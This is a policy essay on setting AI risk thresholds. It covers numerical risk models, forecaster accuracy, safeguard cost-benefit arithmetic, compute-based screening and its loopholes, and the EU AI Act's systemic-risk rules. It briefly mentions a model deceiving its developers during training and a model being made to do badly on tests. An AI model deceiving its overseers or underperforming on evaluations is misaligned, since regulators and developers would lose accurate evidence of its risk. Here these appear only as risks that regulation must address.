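The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Murray and colleagues estimate that there are ten groups, with a range of 1 to 40. They start with about 700 ransomware operations worldwide and assume that about a third are the right size, that 40% of those target companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through a software vulnerability. Three methods of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and Murray and colleagues chose 200.

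The next step is to estimate how AI changes each input. Murray and colleagues chose tasks of increasing difficulty from two cybersecurity benchmarks and asked experts what each input would be if criminals had an AI system that could complete a given task. They used a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, discuss them and estimate again. They approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The human panel covered only one risk model, on ransomware, because it required about 50 estimates per expert in each round. For the other eight risk models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists.

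Finally, a computer drew a value for each input from the experts' ranges, multiplied the values together and repeated this 100,000 times. The table gives the results for the ransomware model, using the simulated experts.

| AI available to attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best systems of autumn 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
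| Systems that can complete all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

Better AI roughly doubles the most likely loss, but the high estimate for the 2025 systems is about 200 times the low one. An automatic trigger set at $500 million a year would fall well inside the ranges for both the 2025 systems and the better AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage, though they think the results can help compare options, such as which defences to prioritise.

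The choice of estimator also makes a large difference. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these gaps multiply, the human panel's estimate of how much AI increases total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. This gap arose without anyone trying to get a low number. A company that wanted one could choose simulated experts and truthfully describe the method as published research.

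In two of the nine models, the best AI of the time appeared to make attackers less dangerous. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but part of the apparent drop in risk came from how the method handled uncertainty. The simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline did, which left out some very damaging outcomes and lowered the average.

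The models also assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's dangerous abilities, so effective safeguards don't lower the risk estimates. They don't account in any detail for how defenders might respond, including by using AI themselves.

### A comparison with a laboratory trial

Waiting for a disaster is an impractical way to check a small probability. If the risk of an epidemic is 0.3% a year, it would take about 230 years to have an even chance of seeing one. Forecasters can instead predict something that happens sooner, such as whether AI helps novices in a laboratory.

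Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, ran such a trial in 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or the internet plus several AI models, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. They had eight weeks to complete three core tasks in reconstructing a virus. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many would succeed.

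| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The percentages imply that about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. A 27% success rate would have meant about 21 successes, which is hard to reconcile with four. AI companies have since released much more capable models, so the trial is a better test of the forecasters than of how much AI can help novices now.

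Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. They expected it to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, and they expected it to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. A regulator could not correct both errors by raising or lowering every estimate.

When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have followed the group.

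Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median estimate was 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk, whereas Righetti's scenario multiplied it by about seven. The scenarios differ, and Righetti's includes help with planning, but there is no agreed way to convert a capability result into a level of risk.

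### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Even a poor estimate can be good enough for some decisions. Let p be the yearly probability that a model leads to a disaster, L the loss if it does, e the share of the risk that a safeguard removes, and C the yearly cost of the safeguard. The safeguard prevents an average loss of p × L × e a year, so it is worth requiring when

p × L × e > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the probability at which a rule should require the safeguard:

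p* = C / (e × L)

Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, which according to Righetti is the level OpenAI's safety framework uses to define severe harm. Suppose also that the safeguard costs $70 million a year and removes 70% of the risk, close to the 68% implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. Then p* is $70 million divided by $70 billion, or 0.1% a year.

The right trigger depends on the safeguard. If the only effective measure were a delay that cost $2 billion a year, p* would be about 2.9%. A single risk threshold would be too high for cheap safeguards or too low for expensive ones. A law could instead require cheap safeguards at low levels of risk and delays only at much higher levels.

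The size of the loss matters just as much as its probability. In Righetti's model, a typical epidemic kills 2.5 million people, a loss of about $21 trillion at the report's rate of roughly $8 million per death. The $70 million safeguard would then be worth requiring at a probability of about 1 in 200,000 a year. Across the report's range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths, that trigger varies by a factor of 100.

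The probability also has to measure the risk from the model in question. The biological studies estimate how dangerous the world becomes once AI has a certain ability, regardless of which company's model provides it. If attackers could switch to a competitor's equally capable model, a safeguard on one model would remove much less than 70% of the risk.

A rule should also specify which summary of an uncertain estimate it uses. The formula needs the mean because the formula concerns average losses. If a forecaster's 90% range runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, with the usual skew towards high values, the mean is about 2.7 times the median. A company could then report a median of 0.05% and appear to fall below the 0.1% trigger, although the mean was 0.13%. Presenting such uncertainty in a form that decision-makers can use is an open problem, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

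### How noise and bias affect the trigger

Suppose the trigger is 0.1% and 90% of estimates fall between a tenth of the true risk and ten times the true risk. This is similar to the ranges in the biological and cyber models, though those ranges reflect the estimators' own view of their uncertainty, and their actual errors could be larger. Suppose also that the estimates are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a normal distribution, and that an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

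The rule fails to trigger for a dangerous model with a true risk of 0.3% if the estimate is less than a third of that. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of ten is 1.645 standard deviations, so a factor of three is about 0.78, and a normally distributed value falls at least that far below the centre 22% of the time. For a low-risk model with a true risk of 0.03%, the same method gives a 19% chance that the estimate is high enough to set off the trigger. The table shows how these figures change with biased estimates, a lower trigger or more estimates.

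| Estimates and trigger | Chance of missing the dangerous model | Chance of a false trigger for the low-risk model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One unbiased estimate, trigger at 0.1% | 22% | 19% |
| One estimate biased three times too low, trigger at 0.1% | 50% | 5% |
| One estimate biased three times too low, trigger at 0.033% | 22% | 19% |
| One unbiased estimate, trigger at 0.033% | 6% | 47% |
| Average of four independent unbiased estimates, trigger at 0.1% | 6% | 4% |
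| Average of four estimates, all biased three times too low, trigger at 0.1% | 50% | Under 1% |

If risk estimates are consistently three times too low, a rule that usually catches the dangerous model will catch it only about half the time. A bias of that size is plausible. The simulated cyber experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts', slightly more than a threefold difference, and a company with a product to release also has a motive to lower its estimate.

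Cutting the trigger to a third of its level would exactly cancel the bias if every estimate were three times too low, but in practice a regulator would not know that. If it cut the trigger anyway, companies that gave honest estimates would face false triggers for nearly half of their low-risk models, and a company that expected the cut could lower its estimates further. Any fixed safety margin has this weakness, including the one the EU asks developers to build in.

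A safety margin can be worthwhile even when estimates are honest, because missing a dangerous model costs more than a false trigger. Missing the dangerous model saves $70 million but forgoes $210 million a year in prevented losses, a net cost of $140 million. A false trigger costs $70 million and prevents $21 million in losses, a net cost of $49 million. On these numbers, lowering the trigger to 0.033% reduces the total cost of mistakes only if there are fewer than about 1.6 low-risk models for each dangerous one. The size of the second stage's margin should therefore depend partly on how well the first-stage screen filters out low-risk models.

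### When more estimates help

Averaging four risk estimates with unrelated errors reduces both missed risks and false alarms, whereas lowering the trigger reduces only missed risks. The average used here is the geometric mean, which suits errors that multiply and halves the typical error on a logarithmic scale.

Estimators read the same papers and often share assumptions. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, averaging four estimates reduces the chance of a miss only from 22% to 16%, and adding more estimates could never bring it below 13%. A regulator would probably gain more from two teams with different methods than from ten that use the same model.

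Human panels are also expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes replacing them with language models, which would make estimates cheap enough to produce widely and update often. Averaging repeated runs can make such estimates more reliable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the same question five times each. The reliability of a single run was 0.54, on a scale where 1 means that repeated runs fully agree on how the models differ. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.85, almost exactly what one would expect if the differences between runs were random.

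That makes the answers more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. If models learn the same mistaken belief from similar training data, they will repeat it when asked again. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts disagreed less than the human experts and did not improve after another round. The researchers suspect that the simulated experts' personas were too similar.

Mixing superforecasters with subject experts may help more. Superforecasters' predictions came closer than virologists' to the laboratory results, although the groups were small. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, it is still unclear whether superforecasters can judge highly technical questions, such as how much a given ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. A sensible panel would include both groups, and a regulator could choose the members so that the developer could not pick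 the most optimistic ones.

### Whether an official would do better

Noise in risk estimates is not enough to justify the advisory thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommend. An official who has only the estimate, and requires the safeguard whenever it exceeds 0.1%, will make the same mistakes as a rule that does so automatically.

Suppose instead that the official also has independent intelligence about attackers that is as informative as the original estimate, and weights the two equally. The chance of missing the dangerous model falls from 22% to 13%, and the chance of a false trigger for the low-risk model falls from 19% to 11%. In Alder's case, the official knew that the model had done poorly on the practical steps where novices get stuck. A result like that might reasonably change the decision if the estimate did not already include it.

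Incentives can easily cancel this advantage. If the same official is under pressure to allow releases and acts only when the combined evidence points to a risk above 0.3%, they have a 50% chance of missing the dangerous model, even with the extra intelligence. An official who fears blame for a disaster might make the opposite mistake and require safeguards for many low-risk models.

Legislators can build some of this extra information into an automatic rule by requiring several independent estimates, a government figure for the number of likely attackers and, where feasible, a laboratory trial. Discretion is most useful for evidence that the rule's writers didn't think to list. Such evidence could be important because AI changes so quickly, but an official who relies on it should have to say what it is and how much it changes the estimate.

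## Training compute as a first-stage screen, and the alternatives

Training compute is the usual basis for choosing which models to assess closely, partly because it can be roughly estimated from just two facts about a model.

### Counting the operations

For a standard language model, the rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

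Suppose the hypothetical model Alder has 250 billion parameters and learned from 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 250 billion × 20 trillion = 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

That is three times the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but less than a third of the 10<sup>26</sup> that the US government used in 2023.

Outsiders can check the figure against the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, Alder would need 10,000 chips for about 16 weeks. Real chips run well below full speed, so training would take longer. A cloud provider can still calculate an upper limit on the compute from its records of chips and hours, without knowing anything about the model's design or data.

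Some designs make the count ambiguous. In a "mixture of experts", each token passes through only part of the model. Suppose such a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and learns from 20 trillion tokens. The count is 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below both thresholds, if it includes only the parameters in use, and 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, above both, if it includes all of them. The first figure is closer to the work the computers do, but Hooker (2024) complained in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no policy specified how to treat these models.

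### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, attached fairly light duties to its compute threshold. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to tell the government about planned or ongoing training and how they protected the model's weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and any mitigations that followed.

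The order did not require developers to run those tests or adopt any safeguard, and risk estimates triggered no obligations. The Secretary of Commerce could redefine which models the duties covered. Heim and Koessler argue that the reporting duties still pushed companies towards testing and security, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. This is plausible, but there was little chance to observe it. By July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold, and the Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025 (Hoover Institution, 2026).

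A second threshold in the order shows how a screen can be both too broad and too narrow. Reporting began at 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences. xTrimoPGLM exceeded this sixfold, although Hooker saw no sign that models of this size were clearly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Galactica-120B had biological abilities but probably did not count as a biological model.

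### Why compute suits a screen but not a choice of safeguards

Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first-stage screen mainly for practical reasons. Developers can calculate it in advance, so a regulator can act before the model exists. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups. At optimistic 2024 rental prices, they estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $70 million for 10<sup>26</sup>.

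Training with less compute also generally produces a weaker model if the design and training method stay the same, whereas a company can make a model do badly on a test without making it less capable.

Compute is a much weaker predictor of risk. It predicts how well a model predicts text, which partly predicts the model's abilities, which partly predict the harm it might cause. Even if each of these three links is fairly strong, compute can be a poor proxy for risk. For example, if each link had a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, and each quantity depended only on the one before it, compute and risk would have a correlation of about 0.5, and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

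Heim and Koessler therefore match the strength of a duty to the quality of the measure that triggers it. They argue that crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the results should determine the lasting mitigations. This matches the proposal for advisory risk thresholds, which Koessler also co-wrote.

Heim and Koessler make an exception for precautions, which compute alone can trigger until better evidence is available. For example, a thief could steal a model's weights before anyone has tested it, so securing them only after testing could be too late. A regulator could require strong security for any training run above the compute threshold and let the developer relax it later if the model turns out to be safe enough. The EU's presumption is similar in that developers can rebut it.

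A temporary precaution is easier to defend than a permanent one because a mistake does less harm. But Heim and Koessler also say that it is difficult to prove that a model lacks a capability. A precaution meant to last three months could last for the life of the model unless the rule states what evidence is enough to lift it.

### Harmless models caught, dangerous models missed

Hooker thinks compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Governments never justified the numbers they chose, and researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Under a compute threshold, two models trained with equal compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training.

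Much of the evidence comes from small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The average score of the best small models on one public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

These comparisons are based on parameter counts, which exaggerate the difference in compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developer used about 3.5 trillion. Llama-3 8B therefore took about a fifth of the compute by the formula above, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. The comparison still supports Hooker's point that more compute does not guarantee a better model, but less strongly than it would if the models differed as much in compute as in parameters.

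Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, acknowledges that small models sometimes outperform larger ones but argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear there first. Both claims can be true, because a new ability may appear first in a very large model and reach small ones a year or two later. A fixed threshold would then give early warning but miss the later spread.

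The first part of that reply became harder to defend in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which work through a problem before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that o1-mini beat many leading models at maths and coding, although its training compute was almost certainly below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. A screen for cyber risk, where coding ability matters most, should catch models like these.

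Better training methods also make a fixed threshold less effective over time. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a developer could match Alder with 10<sup>25</sup> operations after one year and about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two. Lowering the threshold at the same rate would bring in ever smaller developers. Falling hardware prices would also bring in smaller developers, even if the threshold stayed the same. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute that a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. On that trend, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost only $7 million by about 2031.

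It is unclear whether the threshold should fall at all. A regulator might reasonably raise it if defences improve or models at the current threshold prove harmless. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of improvement in training methods as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall.

### Ways to stay under the threshold

Some techniques let a developer make a model more capable without using much more training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much compute four of them save and suggests how regulators could adjust the compute count.

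| Technique | What the developer does | Suggested adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further on specialised data | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Model reuse | Trains a new model with help from an existing one, for instance on its outputs (distillation) | Assume a saving of up to about 10 times |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | Assume a saving of 20–76% |
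| Extra inference | Lets the model compute for longer on each answer | Count inference too: 100 to 1,000 times more of it usually saves about 100 times the training compute |

Suppose a developer uses distillation to match Alder with 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the original compute. The new model falls below the EU's threshold, but a tenfold adjustment would raise its count to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The adjustment would also penalise a developer whose distilled model was much weaker than its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings. As a regulator adds such corrections, the screen depends more on the uncertain estimates of ability that it was meant to postpone.

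Extra inference is the hardest to include in the count because it happens after training and users partly control it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that it could let a model below the threshold match those above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach". A threshold that included inference would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. However, the gains from extra inference eventually level off, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it.

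Even developers acting in good faith can disagree with regulators about which compute to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether compute counts if a training run fails and restarts, or if it produces synthetic data for a later model. US states could answer differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not another. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for a common standard meant to reduce gaming without discouraging work to reduce risk. Counting safety training towards the total, for example, would give a developer just below the threshold a reason to do less of it.

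### The dispute over post-training

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict huge amounts of text, then refine its behaviour and abilities in post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They note that the research linking compute to performance concerns pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, or 14% in the largest case they knew of for a language model. Developers, often at other companies, also fine-tune the same model many times, so recounting compute for each version would be burdensome.

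These were good reasons in mid-2024. Since then, companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. By July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training took 10–20% of all training compute, and many observers expected the share to grow.

At 1%, the choice of what to count hardly ever matters. Suppose instead that a developer spends 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations on pretraining and 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> on reinforcement learning. The model exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> only if both phases count. If only pretraining counts, a developer could avoid the screen by moving work to reinforcement learning, without giving up much ability. Caputo (2025) argues more broadly that regulators could track pretraining through the resources it needs and roughly predict the results, so rules that rely on it weaken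 if progress comes from elsewhere.

The practical objection still applies to small changes by other companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts typical fine-tuning at less than 1% of pretraining compute. A reasonable compromise would count all the compute the original developer uses before release, and count later changes by others only when they are large. The EU already adds up the compute used before release, including for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

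### How many models the thresholds catch

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and two with more than 10<sup>26</sup> (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos had found around 20 above the lower threshold and none above the higher one. Both numbers are probably well above the 2025 count now.

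| Threshold | April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2028 (90% range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | About 30 | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2 | 81 (45–148) |

The forecasts extend past trends in a database of notable models, so they may leave out less prominent ones. They also don't show how many models a particular law covers, since some models are available only in other countries.

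A regulator that can assess 30 models properly may not be able to do the same for 165. One solution is to raise the threshold as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning expect that a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Hooker would instead examine the top 5–10% of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests for specific dangers.

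Moving thresholds keep the workload steady, but a model does not become safer because a competitor trains a bigger one. If Alder can help terrorists today, it will still be able to when the largest run reaches 10<sup>27</sup> operations and the threshold no longer covers Alder. A moving threshold works best for discovering new dangers. Once a regulator knows that an ability is dangerous, it needs a way to keep covering the models that have that ability.

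### A divide between companies and other experts

In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, private-sector respondents differed most from the others on whether regulators should use compute thresholds to identify systems for further scrutiny. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.17, and the others averaged 0.79. Only about 25 respondents worked in the private sector, so a few strong opinions could have moved their average noticeably.

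Overall, respondents were lukewarm about having compute thresholds (0.28), and they disagreed more about this than about any other statement. They were more supportive of using compute to select systems for scrutiny (0.68) and of requiring further risk assessment above a threshold (0.97). They agreed most strongly that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). In the public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside the survey, 26 of the 45 participants said compute thresholds should complement other kinds of threshold, three thought compute was enough, and four strongly opposed using it.

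### Other possible screens

Every alternative has its own false alarms and misses, and some arrive too late to influence training.

| Screen | Known before training? | Harmless cases it may catch | Dangerous cases it may miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Yes | Large but weak models | Small, distilled or inference-heavy models |
| Capability tests | No | Able models with good safeguards | Models that developers test badly |
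| Number of users | No | Popular but weak products | Models that a few attackers use or steal |
| Revenue | Yes | Large firms with modest AI projects | Well-funded laboratories with few sales |
| Research spending | Yes | Large developers with harmless models | Cheaper developers behind the leaders |
| List of uses | Sometimes | Routine work in a listed field | Dangers that arise in training or unlisted uses |

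Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if capability tests decided which developers are covered, a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for dangerous abilities. A law that uses training compute as the screen can require the developer to look. This is a strong reason to keep capability tests for the second stage, even if they become much more accurate.

User numbers make sense as a screen for harms that grow with reach. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires systemic risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But user numbers are a poor guide to the risk of terrorism, where one user may be enough. Nor can anyone reliably count the users of a model whose weights are free to download.

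A revenue threshold exempts small firms but alone would also cover supermarkets and banks, so California combines it with a compute threshold. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, similarly combined compute with cost, covering models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that figure would have risen as prices fell. The cost condition would therefore have excluded cheaper models, including any that became dangerous through better methods.

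Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to screen companies instead of models. Their illustrative rule covers any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on advanced general-purpose AI research. Companies change more slowly than training methods, so legislators would need to revise the rule less often. The rule would cover every model OpenAI builds, including o1-mini. It would also cover dangers that can't be identified from any single model's compute, such as a stolen training secret, a saboteur on the staff or several models working together. Bank regulators similarly use a firm's size to decide which rules apply.

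A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this as they do in banking and labour law, especially since so few firms are involved. A more serious problem is that a dangerous developer might spend too little to be covered. At 2024 prices, $900 million would have paid for about 12 final training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, though much of a real budget would go to staff and experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a spending rule would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, and say they have no very good answer to this. A rule could miss fewer of these developers if it covered any company that passes either a spending threshold or a compute threshold.

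Lists of uses suit harms that depend on the setting, such as discrimination in hiring, but they can be very broad. Texas's HB 1709, a bill under consideration until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects access to jobs, loans and other services. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it might have covered an employer that posted a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. Even a broad list would do little about a model that deceives its developers during training.

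### What a good second stage can repair

A screen that selects too many models can be tolerable if a closer assessment quickly clears the low-risk ones. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, of which 10 are dangerous and 990 are low-risk. A narrow screen selects nine dangerous models and 91 low-risk ones, while a wide screen selects all 10 dangerous models and 290 low-risk ones. The assessment then leads to safeguards for 90% of the dangerous models it covers and, by mistake, for 10% of the low-risk ones.

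| Arrangement | Models assessed | Dangerous models given safeguards | Low-risk models given safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No screen | 1,000 | 9 | 99 |
| Narrow screen | 100 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Wide screen | 300 | 9 | 29 |
| Narrow screen, perfect assessment | 100 | 9 | 0 |

A perfect assessment eliminates all the false alarms from the narrow screen, but it cannot find the tenth dangerous model because nobody assesses it. In general, the share of dangerous models that get safeguards is the share that the screen flags multiplied by the share of those that the assessment identifies as dangerous, so neither stage can make up for what the other misses.

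But a wide screen isn't always best. In the previous section's example, missing a dangerous model cost a net $140 million a year and a false trigger cost $49 million. The wide screen would then avoid about $126 million in missed risk but add nearly $1 billion in unnecessary safeguards. If the assessment wrongly restricted only 1% of low-risk models, the extra false triggers would cost about $98 million, and the wide screen would be worthwhile as long as the 200 extra assessments cost less than about $28 million in total. An automatic trigger therefore needs a narrower screen when the risk estimates are poor.

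Instead of widening the screen, a regulator could catch missed models by following up on incidents, surprising test results and reports from staff, with the legal power to order a second-stage assessment of any model they point to. This would work better than random checks. If a regulator tested 45 of the 900 models that the narrow screen ignored, it would have only a 5% chance of finding the dangerous one. The law may not treat every model below a threshold as safe anyway. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that courts and regulators could use compute as a rough guide to risk even where no formal threshold exists.

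## The EU AI Act: a compute presumption followed by a test of acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act combines a compute screen with a closer assessment of each model's risk. It has one track for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and another for AI systems with particular uses, such as sorting job applications. The general-purpose track is more relevant here because a developer's own risk assessment can oblige the developer to add safeguards or hold a model back.

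### From a compute count to a duty

Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs to the "systemic risk" class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act treats training compute only as evidence of these capabilities, presuming that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has them.

The Commission can also place a model in the class regardless of its compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This lets it reach small or distilled models that the compute threshold misses. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions reach and scaffolding (software built around a model to help it carry out tasks) as reasons a model below the threshold might pose systemic risks. The legal criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's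 *Annex 13*, begin with the model's size, data and compute. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive.

Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. In the notification, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it must reject them, and the model stays in the class. According to the summary in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission's guidelines require these arguments to concern the model's capabilities, so a developer probably cannot get its model out of the class just by pointing to good safeguards.

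The timing also makes the presumption hard to rebut. The developer of Alder, the hypothetical model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, would know from its training plan that the model would cross the threshold, so the two weeks could run out before the model was ready to test. The developer would then have to argue from predictions, and large but weak models are hard to recognise at this stage. Article 52 lets developers ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if the Commission designated their model individually.

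*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, requires the developer of a model in this class to test the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and mitigate possible systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The article doesn't set a limit on risk or specify particular safeguards. If a model poses a 1 in 5,000 chance of a disaster each year, its developer must "mitigate" that risk, but the Act doesn't specify by how much.

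### What the Commission can do if it disagrees

If a developer concludes that its model is safe enough but the Commission has doubts, the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can conduct its own evaluation under *Article 92*. It can do so if the information from the developer is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

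Article 93 allows the Commission to request mitigation if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It "may" use these powers only where "necessary and appropriate", and no test score or risk estimate obliges it to act.

Read literally, the wording requires an evaluation before the Commission can request safeguards, but not before it can request a withdrawal, even though a withdrawal is usually much more costly. In practice, the words "necessary and appropriate" would probably stop the Commission from withdrawing a model on weak evidence.

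A developer can also offer its own safeguards during talks with the AI Office, even in a case that began with a regulator's concern. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the case.

### The Code of Practice

Because "assess and mitigate" is vague, the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a more detailed Code of Practice and published the final version in July 2025. More than a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups commented on drafts, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers systemic risk.

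A company that signs the Code first writes a framework, which it must adopt within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before releasing it. In the framework, the company describes its risk tiers and outlines the safeguards each tier would require. It also forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

The company then assesses each model in four steps:

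1. Identify the systemic risks. These always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity.
3. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If not, add safeguards and start again.

Measure 3.4 of the Code requires a risk estimate, but the estimate need not contain numbers. A company can give a single label such as "moderate", combine "unlikely" with "high" impact, or give a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. For Alder's biological risk, the assessor could report a 0.004% to 0.1% chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people or more, or report that such an attack is unlikely and its impact high. Nobody could compare the second answer with a numerical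 limit, and two companies might mean very different things by "unlikely".

Companies may have less choice of format over time, because they must use methods that are at least state of the art, and researchers have now published numerical models of biological and cyber risk. The AI Office could reasonably ask why a company that has far more information about its own model than the researchers have offered only a label. The company could just as reasonably answer that the published ranges are so wide that a number would give a false sense of precision.

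### How the estimate enters the decision

Measure 4.1 requires a company to define measurable tiers based on model capabilities. Including risk estimates in the tiers is optional. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so that the company considers the next level of danger before the model reaches it. A company can use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, except for the four risks that every company must assess.

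A company must therefore estimate the risk and take the estimate into account, but can base its threshold entirely on capabilities. Koessler and colleagues recommended something very close to this in their proposal for advisory risk thresholds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes companies as comparing their risk estimates with criteria set in advance. That is one way to comply, but the text also permits companies to use their estimates less directly.

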